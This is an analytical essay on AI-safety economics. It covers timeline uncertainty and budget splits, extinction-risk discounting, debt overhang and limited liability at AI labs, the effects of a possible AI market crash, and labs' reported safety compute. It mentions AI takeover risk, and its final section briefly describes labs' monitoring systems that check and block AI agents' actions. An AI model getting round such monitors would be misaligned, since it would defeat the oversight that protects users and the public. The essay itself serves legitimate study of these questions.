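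Hobbhahn thinks people who expect AGI later should still consider early arrival plausible, with, for example, more than a 10% chance, and should therefore want a plan for it. But a 10% chance doesn't by itself justify spending most of the budget on that plan. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter gives further reasons to concentrate on early dates. The commenter argues that early arrival is more dangerous, that a world still resembling today's is easier to prepare for, and that work aimed at an early date is more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late date is if AI comes early. The commenter puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years at 50%.

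One reader of Hobbhahn's plan objected that it leaves almost everything to the labs, even though governments have sometimes changed course suddenly. Another doubted that leaving out any single measure would very likely lead to catastrophe, and Hobbhahn agreed that the plan's wording was too strong. The plan also can't consist only of quick work, because some of the security a lab will need when AI takes over its research takes years to develop. A lab that expects AI to take over soon has to start developing that security before the need feels urgent.

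### The case for slow work

Some projects achieve little for years and then grow. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, has grown to more than 10,000 members since Ord co-founded it in 2009. AI governance was barely a field ten years ago and now employs hundreds of people. In the case of a late arrival, plans that depend on today's companies and politicians might be useless, because by 2035 there could be different leading labs, a different government in Washington and a stronger Chinese chip industry.

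Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to work out whether effort does more good if advanced AI arrives early or late, leaving aside how likely each is. Preventing an AI takeover is more valuable if the future would otherwise go well. One researcher guessed that a future without a takeover would be worth 29% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if it did so by 2027, and another guessed 54%, mainly because a sudden early leap would make it easier for a few people to seize power. By these guesses, lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

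The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well pass that test. It advises funders to aim nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People working on problems other than takeover should perhaps look as far ahead as 2045. The numbers only weakly support this, since both researchers say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The point about funders is stronger, and has become more so since the note came out in January, because a project that begins in December 2026 has only about a year to finish before the end of 2027.

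Slow research might be useful even if it is unfinished when AI arrives. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems could take over an incomplete project, and that the existing work would help people direct them. If the unfinished five-year programme kept a tenth of its value in the early case, it would be worth 60 instead of 50. If it kept half, it would be worth 100. The benefit depends on whether people can trust those systems to do the research, which safety research still has to establish.

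### Dividing the budget

Suppose that a funder divides its budget between fast work, which helps only if AI arrives early, and slow work, which helps only if it arrives late. Spending everything on fast work would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points in the early case. Spending everything on slow work would lower it by 10 points in the late case. Returns diminish, so four times the money does only twice the good. With equal odds, the results are:

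| Share spent on fast work | Risk reduction if AI arrives early | If AI arrives late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 0 | 10 |
| 80% | 17.9 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| 50% | 14.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the chance of early arrival is 50%, the best split gives 80% of the budget to fast work. If the chance is 25%, that share falls to 31%. Splitting the budget is worthwhile because of diminishing returns. If every dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should spend everything on fast work at equal odds, however uncertain the date.

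The best split also depends heavily on the forum commenter's claim that early work stays useful. If each dollar of fast work did as much for the late case as 17 cents of slow work, the funder should again put everything into fast work. Nobody has measured how much fast work helps in the late case, and it probably varies a lot. Better monitoring tools might stay useful for years, while a detailed plan for today's models might not.

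A funder with a steady income can also change its spending over time. In the example, it could spend the first two years' income on fast work. If AI hadn't arrived by then, it would have 13 years left for slow work, more than enough for a five-year programme. Only projects that take longer than 13 years, or that grow by building on themselves, would need to start now. Real forecasts don't have such a clear gap between early and late arrival, and Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI is almost here. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence should change a plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

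In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as the median date for transformative AI but couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord wants governments to prepare for early arrival while also building institutions and treaties that could take many years. In the essay, Ord suspects that people who already work on AI safety prepare so heavily for early dates that they may be betting on them. Another forum commenter disagrees, arguing that few of these people work on delaying AI, which would matter most if it were close. *Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 forum post, recommends measures that work whatever the date, such as a pause. A funder that finds such measures has less need to guess the date but must still judge whether they are achievable.

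### Why danger makes people impatient

The possibility of catastrophe also affects how much people value the distant future. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit of 100 in thirty years is worth 41 today. If there is also a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would leave nobody to enjoy it, the chance of receiving the benefit is 55%, and it is worth about 22 today, almost the same as if it were discounted at 5% with no risk of disaster.

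Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare extinction with ordinary death. Let M be the yearly chance of human extinction and m a person's yearly chance of dying from other causes. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by

(1 − M)(1 − m)

because either event would prevent that person from enjoying it. Someone who cares just as much about descendants, in a family where births replace deaths, multiplies it by only

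1 − M

Descendants can carry on after an individual death, but not after extinction. If the annual risk of extinction (M) is 2% and the annual risk of individual death (m) is 1%, the selfish person discounts the future by about 3% a year and the family by 2%. If M rises to 4%, both discount rates rise by about 2 percentage points.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the threat. This exception is important because safety research is meant to lower the threat.

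To see when the paradox holds, suppose that each year of human survival is worth 1, impatience (ρ) is 3% and the hazard rate (h) never changes. The whole future is then worth 1/(ρ + h), and measures that reduce the hazard are worth:

| Yearly hazard | Value of the future | Removing 1 point of hazard now | Removing all of it now | Removing all of it in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
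| 10% | 7.7 | 0.6 | 25.6 | 13.4 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 0.1 | 30.3 | 5.8 |

The paradox holds for small improvements. When the danger is high, removing one percentage point of it does little good, because the rest will probably cause a catastrophe soon anyway. But an immediate and complete solution is worth more when the danger is greater. If the solution takes five years, its value eventually falls as the danger rises, because at an annual hazard of 30% humanity has less than a one-in-four chance of lasting that long. Great danger can therefore justify spending heavily on quick measures and little on slow ones.

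The paradox is weaker if the danger is temporary. If the hazard lasts only five years, removing one percentage point of it is worth 1.4 when the hazard is 2% and 1.0 when it is 10%. That is a much smaller drop than the one from 5.0 to 0.6 without the five-year limit. A temporary hazard may fit AI better, at least for people who expect most of the danger during a short takeoff.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what share of its consumption humanity should give up every year, forever, to remove various dangers from AI. The answers depend on the discount rate and on how fast AI makes the economy grow:

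| Danger | Yearly growth with AI | Share worth giving up at a 3% discount rate | At a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction in 100 years | 30% | 92% | 27% |
| Certain extinction in 100 years | 5% | 58% | 11% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 30% | 87% | 81% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 5% | 71% | 69% |

A constant 2% yearly hazard from an unrelated cause would raise the discount rate from 3% to 5%. That greatly weakens the case for preventing a distant catastrophe but hardly affects the case for preventing an immediate one. The shares are high partly because safe AI would make humanity so rich, and they describe what people ought to pay under the model's assumptions. Neither paper tests whether people who learn about a danger spend less on preventing it.

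Ordinary impatience may matter more. *The Paradox of Doom* cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a benefit 15 years away is worth less than 2% of its full value even if nobody fears extinction.

### How far ahead investors look

Investors can also make a lab impatient, and so can the short life of its chips. Chips that a lab buys today would be obsolete long before the late date in the example. The computing equipment on Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus loses about $93 million of value a month if it lasts five years. A lab that left its chips idle while it tested a model would get nothing for that money. But it could use them to serve customers or do safety research during the tests, so caution isn't necessarily expensive.

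Venture capital funds usually last about ten years, after which their managers have to return the money, so a four-year-old fund that invests in a lab can't wait 15 years for a payoff. But it can sell its stake to a more patient investor, so it should care about the lab's distant prospects if they affect the price. Slow safety research may not raise the price much, because buyers can't easily judge its quality.

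When a company first sells shares to the public, "lock-up" agreements usually stop insiders from selling theirs for about six months. Staff and early investors therefore have a strong interest in the share price when the lock-up ends, which might make them reluctant to announce a costly delay before then. These effects of chips, funds and lock-ups on safety research are plausible inferences that have not been measured.

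There is better evidence from other companies about how a stock-market listing, which Anthropic has been preparing for, affects research. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared companies that listed with similar ones that planned to but withdrew. Listing lowered the quality of companies' own inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. Many inventors left the listed companies, which also bought more technology from outside.

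Listed companies in the United States have long had to report their results every quarter, which gives managers a reason to cut spending that won't pay off soon. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for a 2005 paper, and around 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, though this doesn't show how much they actually cut. Studies of reporting rules have had mixed results. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that American companies invested less after they were required to report more often in the mid-20th century. But Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Rajgopal found no clear effect on investment when Britain introduced more frequent reporting in 2007.

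None of these studies measured safety research. It could be easy to cut because it rarely brings in revenue quickly, or hard to cut if customers and regulators insist on it. The effect of a stock market listing also depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can ignore shareholders who want quick profits, but he has used that freedom to build data centres faster.

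## Debt, limited liability and what a crash would do to safety

Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a lab fails while it owes money, or harms people it can't compensate, its lenders, suppliers and victims bear the rest of the loss. The owners therefore have less reason to prevent bad outcomes than if they bore the whole loss. The size of this effect depends on what the lab owes and how much its owners still have to lose.

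### Why owners refuse worthwhile measures

Return to the build-out that costs 100 and pays 500 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 20. Suppose the owners put up 20 and borrow the other 80. Ignoring interest, the lenders break even if they expect to get 80 back. If AI disappoints, they can recover only the 20 that the project is worth, so the lab must promise them an amount F that satisfies

0.3 × F + 0.7 × 20 = 80

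which makes F 220. The owners then get 280 if AI succeeds and nothing if it disappoints, for an expected payoff of 84. After subtracting their 20, they expect to gain 64, the same as if they had paid for everything themselves.

Suppose the lab could spend 10 on a measure that raises the bad payoff from 20 to 50. The lab might adapt the data centre so that other customers could use it, or fix a weakness that would otherwise ruin the product's reputation. The measure raises the expected payoff by 0.7 × 30 = 21, more than twice its cost.

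| | If AI succeeds | If AI disappoints | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders, without the measure | 220 | 20 | 80 |
| Lenders, with the measure | 220 | 50 | 101 |
| Owners, without the measure | 280 | 0 | 84 |
| Owners, with the measure | 270 | −10 | 74 |

The owners would pay the 10 and the lenders would get the whole 21, so the owners refuse. The economist Stewart Myers described this problem in 1977. It is now called debt overhang, where a firm is reluctant to make a worthwhile investment because the gain would go to its lenders.

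The problem is worse for a lab that expects one of two outcomes. The lab that expects a middling result (a 10% chance of 500, 60% of 180 and 30% of 20) could borrow the same 80 by promising to repay only about 106, because it will probably be able to repay. If a safety measure added 30 to every payoff except the 500, the lab's owners would keep the extra 30 in the middle case. That gain is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to them, so they would be willing to pay 10 for the measure. The lab that expects one of two outcomes has no middle case, so its owners would gain nothing from the measure.

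Lenders can sometimes solve the problem by sharing the gain. If they cut the debt from 220 to 180 in return for the measure, the owners would get back 12 for the 10 they spend, and the lenders would still be 9 better off. A lab could do even better by committing to the measure before it borrowed. Lenders would then ask for only 150, and the owners' expected gain would rise from 64 to 75. But lenders have to be able to check that the lab keeps its promise, and it is much easier to inspect a building's fire protection than to judge the quality of safety research.

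Owners can also gain by making a project riskier after they have borrowed, as Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in 1976. Economists call this risk-shifting. Suppose a hastier plan would pay 600 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The total expected payoff would fall from 164 to 150. The owners' share would rise from 84 to 0.25 × (600 − 220) = 95, while the lenders' share would fall from 80 to 55. Lenders who expect risk-shifting charge more or limit what the lab may do, but they can't foresee every choice.

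### Harm that a lab can't pay for

Unlike lenders, outsiders who would be harmed by an accident haven't agreed to the risk. Suppose the build-out has succeeded, so the lab is worth 500 and its owners' share is worth 280. An accident would do 1,000 of harm to outsiders, and a measure costing 15 would lower its probability by two percentage points. The measure is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 to society. But the owners can't lose more than their 280, so it is worth only 0.02 × 280 = 5.6 to them, and they don't buy it.

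The legal scholar Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, because a court can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. Debt makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. If the lab had no debt, its owners would have 500 at stake and the safety measure would be worth 10 to them, still less than it costs. They would buy it only if they had more than 750 to lose.

Governments often respond by requiring companies to buy insurance. An insurer that had to pay the full 1,000 and could see whether the lab had taken the measure would lower the premium by 20 if the lab had. This works for accidents that insurers can afford, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. The main weakness of the safety deposit that Tan proposed is that it couldn't cover one either.

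The same calculation shows why some companies are careful even without insurance. If the owners expect future profits worth 1,000 that an accident would destroy, the measure is worth 20 to them too. A lab that expects large future profits can therefore have good commercial reasons to avoid disasters.

Golbe and Filer explain in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* that even debt can encourage care. Bankruptcy is expensive, so managers of an indebted company may spend more to prevent an accident that would cause it. Only about 10% of American firms in financial distress are liquidated, and owners often keep some of the company after a formal bankruptcy, so they still have something to protect. Debt may also force managers to run the company better. Theory alone can't determine which effects are larger, but all of them should be strongest in companies close to failure.

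A fall in share prices could quickly change this balance for a lab. If it cut the owners' stake from 1,000 to 280, the measure's value to them would fall from 20 to 5.6. Labs may therefore have the most reason to be careful during a boom, when the pressure from rivals to hurry is also greatest.

### What AI companies owe

A lab can have the problems of an indebted company without borrowing. If it has promised to pay 220 for computing power whatever happens, its supplier is in the same position as the lenders in the example. A measure that reduces the losses from failure mainly helps the supplier get paid.

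Anthropic has made large promises of this kind. Its filing for a planned share sale in early November 2026 showed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. An amendment a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026, and that Anthropic expects about half of the total to fall due before the end of 2030.

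At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion of revenue in a year, slightly less than the first year's payments. After that first year, the commitments average about $117 billion a year through the end of 2030. Revenue would have to grow by more than 70% to cover them, before staff and other costs. That is modest given how fast Anthropic has been growing, but the payments would be a heavy burden if growth stopped.

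Anthropic might not have to pay for everything it has committed to buy. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that contractual conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the commitments, or about a quarter. According to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a confidential prospectus that Reuters saw earlier in the autumn described at least $518 billion of spending with six partners over a decade, mostly under deals that Anthropic can't cancel. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It would then own more of the surplus equipment if demand fell.

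Some of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Amazon, also own shares in it. This weakens debt overhang, because they gain from a safety measure both as suppliers and as shareholders. It doesn't strengthen the incentive to prevent harm to outsiders, because neither suppliers nor shareholders bear that harm.

The largest technology companies have promised even more, with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle committing more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, by Bloomberg's count. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Most of these companies could pay for a failed build-out from other profits, so their owners would bear much of the loss. Oracle is more exposed. According to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, its deal to supply OpenAI with computing power would reportedly require another $100 billion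 of borrowing over four years, almost doubling its debt.

Such deals link the companies' fortunes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down* describes Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both an investment and a customer. Households could also bear some of the losses. Electricity companies plan to invest about $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly to serve data centres, and may ask regulators to let them charge ordinary customers for plants and lines that nobody needs after a crash. Nearly 30 American states have proposed or approved separate rates for very large users, which can limit the costs passed on to households.

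In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also worried that AI companies finance each other in complex and opaque ways, so trouble at one could spread to the others.

Share prices had already fallen. The Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported, and was slightly lower on 4 December. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. These losses are serious but much smaller than the 77% fall after the dot-com boom.

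The market for new shares weakened as well. By October, Anthropic was the only technology company still scheduled to sell shares that autumn, according to *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. In early November, investors challenged its proposed $1.5 trillion valuation and doubted that the sale would happen that month, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then circulated plans to sell 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, but told bankers that the pricing information was inaccurate, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026).

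If losses spread through the financial system, governments might step in. Odlyzko told the Bulletin that he would expect the Federal Reserve to inject large amounts of cash, as it did after 2008. That isn't the same as rescuing a lab, but lenders who expected a rescue would charge less. If the government guaranteed the loan in the example, lenders would ask for 80 instead of 220. The owners' expected payoff would rise by 42, all of it at taxpayers' expense. They would want to build even at a 5% chance of success, although the project as a whole is worthwhile only above one in six.

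### Evidence from railroads, airlines and factories

Researchers have long studied whether companies become less safe when money is short. In a 1983 study of American railroads in the 1960s, Devra Golbe found evidence that those in financial difficulty had weaker safety records. The Mercatus Center later compared regulations with accident rates at large freight railroads between 1975 and 2013. Before 1980, heavy economic regulation reduced railroads' profits, bankrupted some and made it harder for others to raise capital. Safety improved greatly after the government loosened those rules. Technology also changed over the period, so better finances may explain only part of the improvement.

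Airlines offer more detailed evidence. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin kept the effect of accidents on profits out of the comparison. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

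That estimate was imprecise, but the relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average. This makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link.

Rose also examined incidents, or hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher profits were associated with more reports at large ones. Airlines have some freedom in what they report, so careful airlines may look worse on this measure.

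The earlier *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found that accidents were no more common in years of low industry-wide profits, and that they continued to decline after the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's performance and its profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One possible explanation is that managers just short of a target are tempted to cut corners to reach it, while those who have clearly missed it have no such reason. If labs behaved similarly, the riskiest time might be just before a share sale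 or an important results announcement, rather than after a crash.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) provides the best evidence on debt and safety in ordinary workplaces. It matched government injury records for individual American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with their owners' financial accounts. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Injuries didn't rise before the debt did, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

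Companies borrow for many reasons, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked for sudden changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety. They used a 2004 tax break on bringing foreign profits home, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices. In each case they compared workplaces whose owners gained or lost cash with similar ones whose owners didn't. Their estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow lowers injuries by about 8–12%. The effect was larger in companies with more debt.

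Golbe and Filer reached the opposite conclusion about debt. They analysed 5,492 safety inspections at 793 plants in 13 industries between 1972 and 1987. Plants with more profitable owners had fewer serious violations, but plants whose owners had more debt generally did too. Both studies could be right, because a company short of money may keep the guards on its machines, which an inspector will check, while cutting training or running the line faster. The later study is more convincing on whether people get hurt, because it counted injuries and compared each workplace with itself over time.

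Other research also mostly finds that weak finances harm safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies in which indebted companies recalled more products and indebted Chinese coal mines had more deaths. But a 1989 study of American nuclear plants, which Golbe and Filer cite, found no evidence that financial strength affected safety. Nuclear plants are among the most closely regulated workplaces, so strict supervision may prevent the safety cuts that other companies make.

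Giving lenders control doesn't seem to improve safety. Loan contracts often set limits on a borrower's finances, and lenders gain power over a company that breaks them. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries and illnesses increase after lenders step in, because lenders press the company to cut costs. In the debt overhang example, lenders would have paid for a measure that protected their loan, but they have much less interest in one that protects workers or the public.

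These studies measured injuries and accidents, not the design of AI systems. Employers bear a larger share of the cost of injuries, through wages, lawsuits and lost production, than a lab would bear of the cost of a catastrophe. If employers still cut back on safety when cash is short, a lab might cut back more. But the measured effects are modest, typically around a tenth or less.

### Smaller budgets and desperate bets

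If AI share prices collapse and labs can no longer raise money easily, safety research looks like an obvious place to save. Its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure, the same reasons Cohn and Wardlaw give for why workplace safety is vulnerable when money is short.

But a lab in trouble would have to cut capability research too. Training new models costs far more than most safety work, and a lab can scale it down at short notice. If a lab halved both, the next model would arrive later, and safety researchers would have made roughly as much progress by then as they would have without the cuts. A crash would therefore increase the danger mainly if labs cut safety by a larger proportion than capability research. They might, since a lab that needs customers quickly has a stronger reason to improve its product than to study risks from models it hasn't built yet.

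The organiser Remmelt Ellen published a forum essay on AI crashes in 2025. A commenter on the same forum described how a slowdown in capabilities could reinforce itself. If models stop improving quickly, investors stop paying, labs cut costs, and models improve even more slowly. This would give safety research more time, though fewer people might be working on it.

A lab close to failure might instead gamble. Suppose that after the crash a lab is worth 150 but owes 220, so its owners would get nothing if it closed. Releasing a new model before testing it properly has a 10% chance of making the lab worth 500 and otherwise leaves it worth 100. The release would lower the lab's expected value from 150 to 140 but raise the owners' expected share from nothing to 28. If it also carried a 2% chance of doing 1,000 of harm to the public, that would make no difference to the owners, because their stake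 is already worthless and limited liability protects their other assets.

Several things could restrain a struggling lab. Failing airlines usually merged instead of closing, and Rose points out that an accident would make them less attractive to a buyer. A struggling lab would also want to sell itself, so it would have a reason to protect its reputation and keep its researchers. Many of them could find work elsewhere and might leave if managers became reckless. But these restraints work best on dangers that a buyer or employee would notice before the sale.

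### Fewer labs and cheaper chips

A crash could also leave fewer labs in the race. In Gan's baseline, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Labs that rely on outside investors would be most at risk of dropping out, while Google could keep funding research from its profits.

A crash might not reduce the number of labs by much, since a failed lab's models and staff would still be valuable. Commenters on Ellen's essay expected that Microsoft might absorb OpenAI, that Amazon could rescue Anthropic and that Musk would keep paying for xAI. Such a purchase could slow the race if the buyer already had a leading lab, because there would be one fewer competitor. Otherwise, the buyer would take the failed lab's place. The surviving labs would also be the ones with the most money, which aren't necessarily the most careful.

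A crash might affect foreign labs less. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to a crash because its policy concentrates on using AI in industries such as manufacturing and logistics. If American labs cut back and Chinese ones didn't, the American lead would shrink, leaving less room for the kind of domestic slowdown Amodei proposes.

Transformer suggests that after a crash, companies rich and determined enough to continue might buy computing power for cents on the dollar and even speed up their research. Whether a lab ended up with more computing power would depend on its budget. If chips fell to a quarter of their price, a lab that kept its whole budget could buy four times as many, but one whose budget fell by 80% could buy 20% fewer than before. A crash could therefore help a rich lab race faster while forcing a poor one to slow down.

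Ellen worries that the remaining researchers, with cheap chips and no investors pressing them to release products, could experiment with new AI designs that need less data and computing power. A breakthrough would make limits on chips less effective, because a lab could build a dangerous system with fewer chips. It would also be hard to predict, unlike progress from building larger data centres.

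Cheap computing power could help safety researchers too, especially those at universities and nonprofits that can't normally afford it. The Vanderbilt law scholar Asad Ramzanali has proposed that Congress let federally funded research centres buy data centres from bankrupt owners and run them as a public cloud service, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. Academics could then get the equipment they need to study large models, though they could also use it to improve those models.

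Either effect would be temporary. Kshirsagar doubts that newcomers could use old chips to challenge companies that can afford the latest, because chips age so quickly. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that AI data centres are also poorly suited to ordinary computing. A long crash would eventually make computing power scarcer, because chipmakers would have delayed new factories. Much of the forecast progress toward AGI depends on rapidly growing computing power, so such a crash might postpone AGI by years.

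### Donations that depend on AI shares

Some of the money for independent safety research comes from people who got rich from technology companies, and more may soon come from fortunes made in AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is in Anthropic shares. Suppose donors own shares worth 100 and give away 5% of their value each year. If the share price falls by 60%, yearly donations fall from 5 to 2, and organisations that hired staff expecting 5 have to lay people off.

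A financial collapse has cut off safety funding before. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a large new fund for projects on AI safety and other long-term risks. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and many groups never received the grants they had been promised.

Donors can protect grantees by selling some shares early or by setting aside several years of grants in cash. A safety funder might still want to keep some AI shares. If they rise when AI is advancing quickly, the funder has the most to give when safety research is most urgent, and loses money mainly when the danger has receded. But share prices can also collapse while AI keeps improving, for instance because competition destroys profits, and the funder would then have little money when it was most needed. Since nobody knows which kind of crash to expect, holding a mix of AI shares and safer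 assets seems wiser than relying on either.

### A chance to regulate

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Ellen argues that a crash would be the best opportunity to restrict AI companies. Executives would be distracted and short of money for lobbying. Journalists would turn against companies they had praised, and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen would rather prepare for a crash than for a serious AI accident, because an accident convincing enough to change politics would mean AI was already very dangerous. A rich industry might also respond to an accident by raising money for systems it called safer.

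Ellen doesn't expect existing AI safety groups to lead this effort. After a crash, people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI, and advice to companies on developing it safely would seem irrelevant. Ellen instead wants a broad movement that includes artists, environmentalists, privacy campaigners and religious groups, most of whom object to AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht fears that a crash would do more harm than good. People who work on AI policy have gained credibility by arguing that AI will be a bigger deal than politicians think. A crash would seem to prove them wrong, even if the technology kept improving, and politicians could use it as an excuse to ignore catastrophic risks. Populist attacks on AI would become more attractive. Leicht also doubts that a crash would stop progress toward advanced AI, since companies have already committed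 the money for several years of computing power. His main advice to advocates with a record of bold predictions is to keep quiet until the debate picks up again.

Ellen and Leicht agree that warnings about AGI would be less persuasive after a crash. They disagree about whether other complaints could produce useful laws, though some probably could. Requiring AI companies to insure themselves against harm would appeal to people worried about defective products as well as those worried about catastrophe. Making labs liable without requiring insurance would achieve less, because a lab that had just lost most of its value couldn't pay large damages. Copyright law or limits on data centres' electricity use might slow AI development, but they wouldn't make any particular model safer.

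Leicht wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when many people thought progress was disappointing. After the advances of 2026, politicians would find it harder to conclude from a fall in share prices that AI doesn't work. A crash now might therefore damage safety advocates' credibility less than Leicht feared. It might also make less difference to the companies' power, since the richest would still earn enormous profits from other businesses.

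Past crises have had mixed effects on regulation. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Transformer that rules adopted after the Great Depression may have supported decades of growth. But after the panic of 1893, American railroads used their financial troubles to win more time to install safer couplers. AI investment has supplied much of America's recent economic growth, so politicians facing a recession might prefer to help labs rather than restrain them.

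A government that guaranteed a lab's loans or bought its data centres could demand outside safety evaluations in return. A lab with no other source of money would have to accept conditions it could have refused during the boom.

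## What labs spend on safety and how they have acted under pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI released some figures on safety in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic had to disclose more before it could offer its shares to the public. Both labs' decisions about pauses, releases and safety promises also allow a rough test of the theories.

### What the figures count

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimates come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also announces a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics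 to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs.

The 6% leaves out the computing used to serve customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Gan (2026) calculates from the same filing, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that paying customers accounted for at most 27%. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If 6% of that 73% was safety work, Anthropic spent about 4% of its computing bill on safety, or $390 million in six months. This is a rough guess, because the July week may not have been typical and the 73% includes computing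 for free users, which isn't research.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't bill customers for the added cost. The 20% applies only to the work covered, so if the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would raise the total cost by 5%.

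Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving today, while research looks for methods that will still work on stronger models. Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents. In August, its system checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach human reviewers.

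The share of computing power a lab reports spending on safety depends heavily on what it counts as safety work and which total it measures against. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe an invented lab that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for programs that detect misuse. If all the other research is about safety, this lab could truthfully report a safety share of 4% of its total computing or 6% of its research computing. Counting the misuse detectors as well would raise those figures to 8% and 11%. Dean and Larsen would also classify any project that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it makes models safer. A lab with a looser definition would report a higher safety share for the same work.

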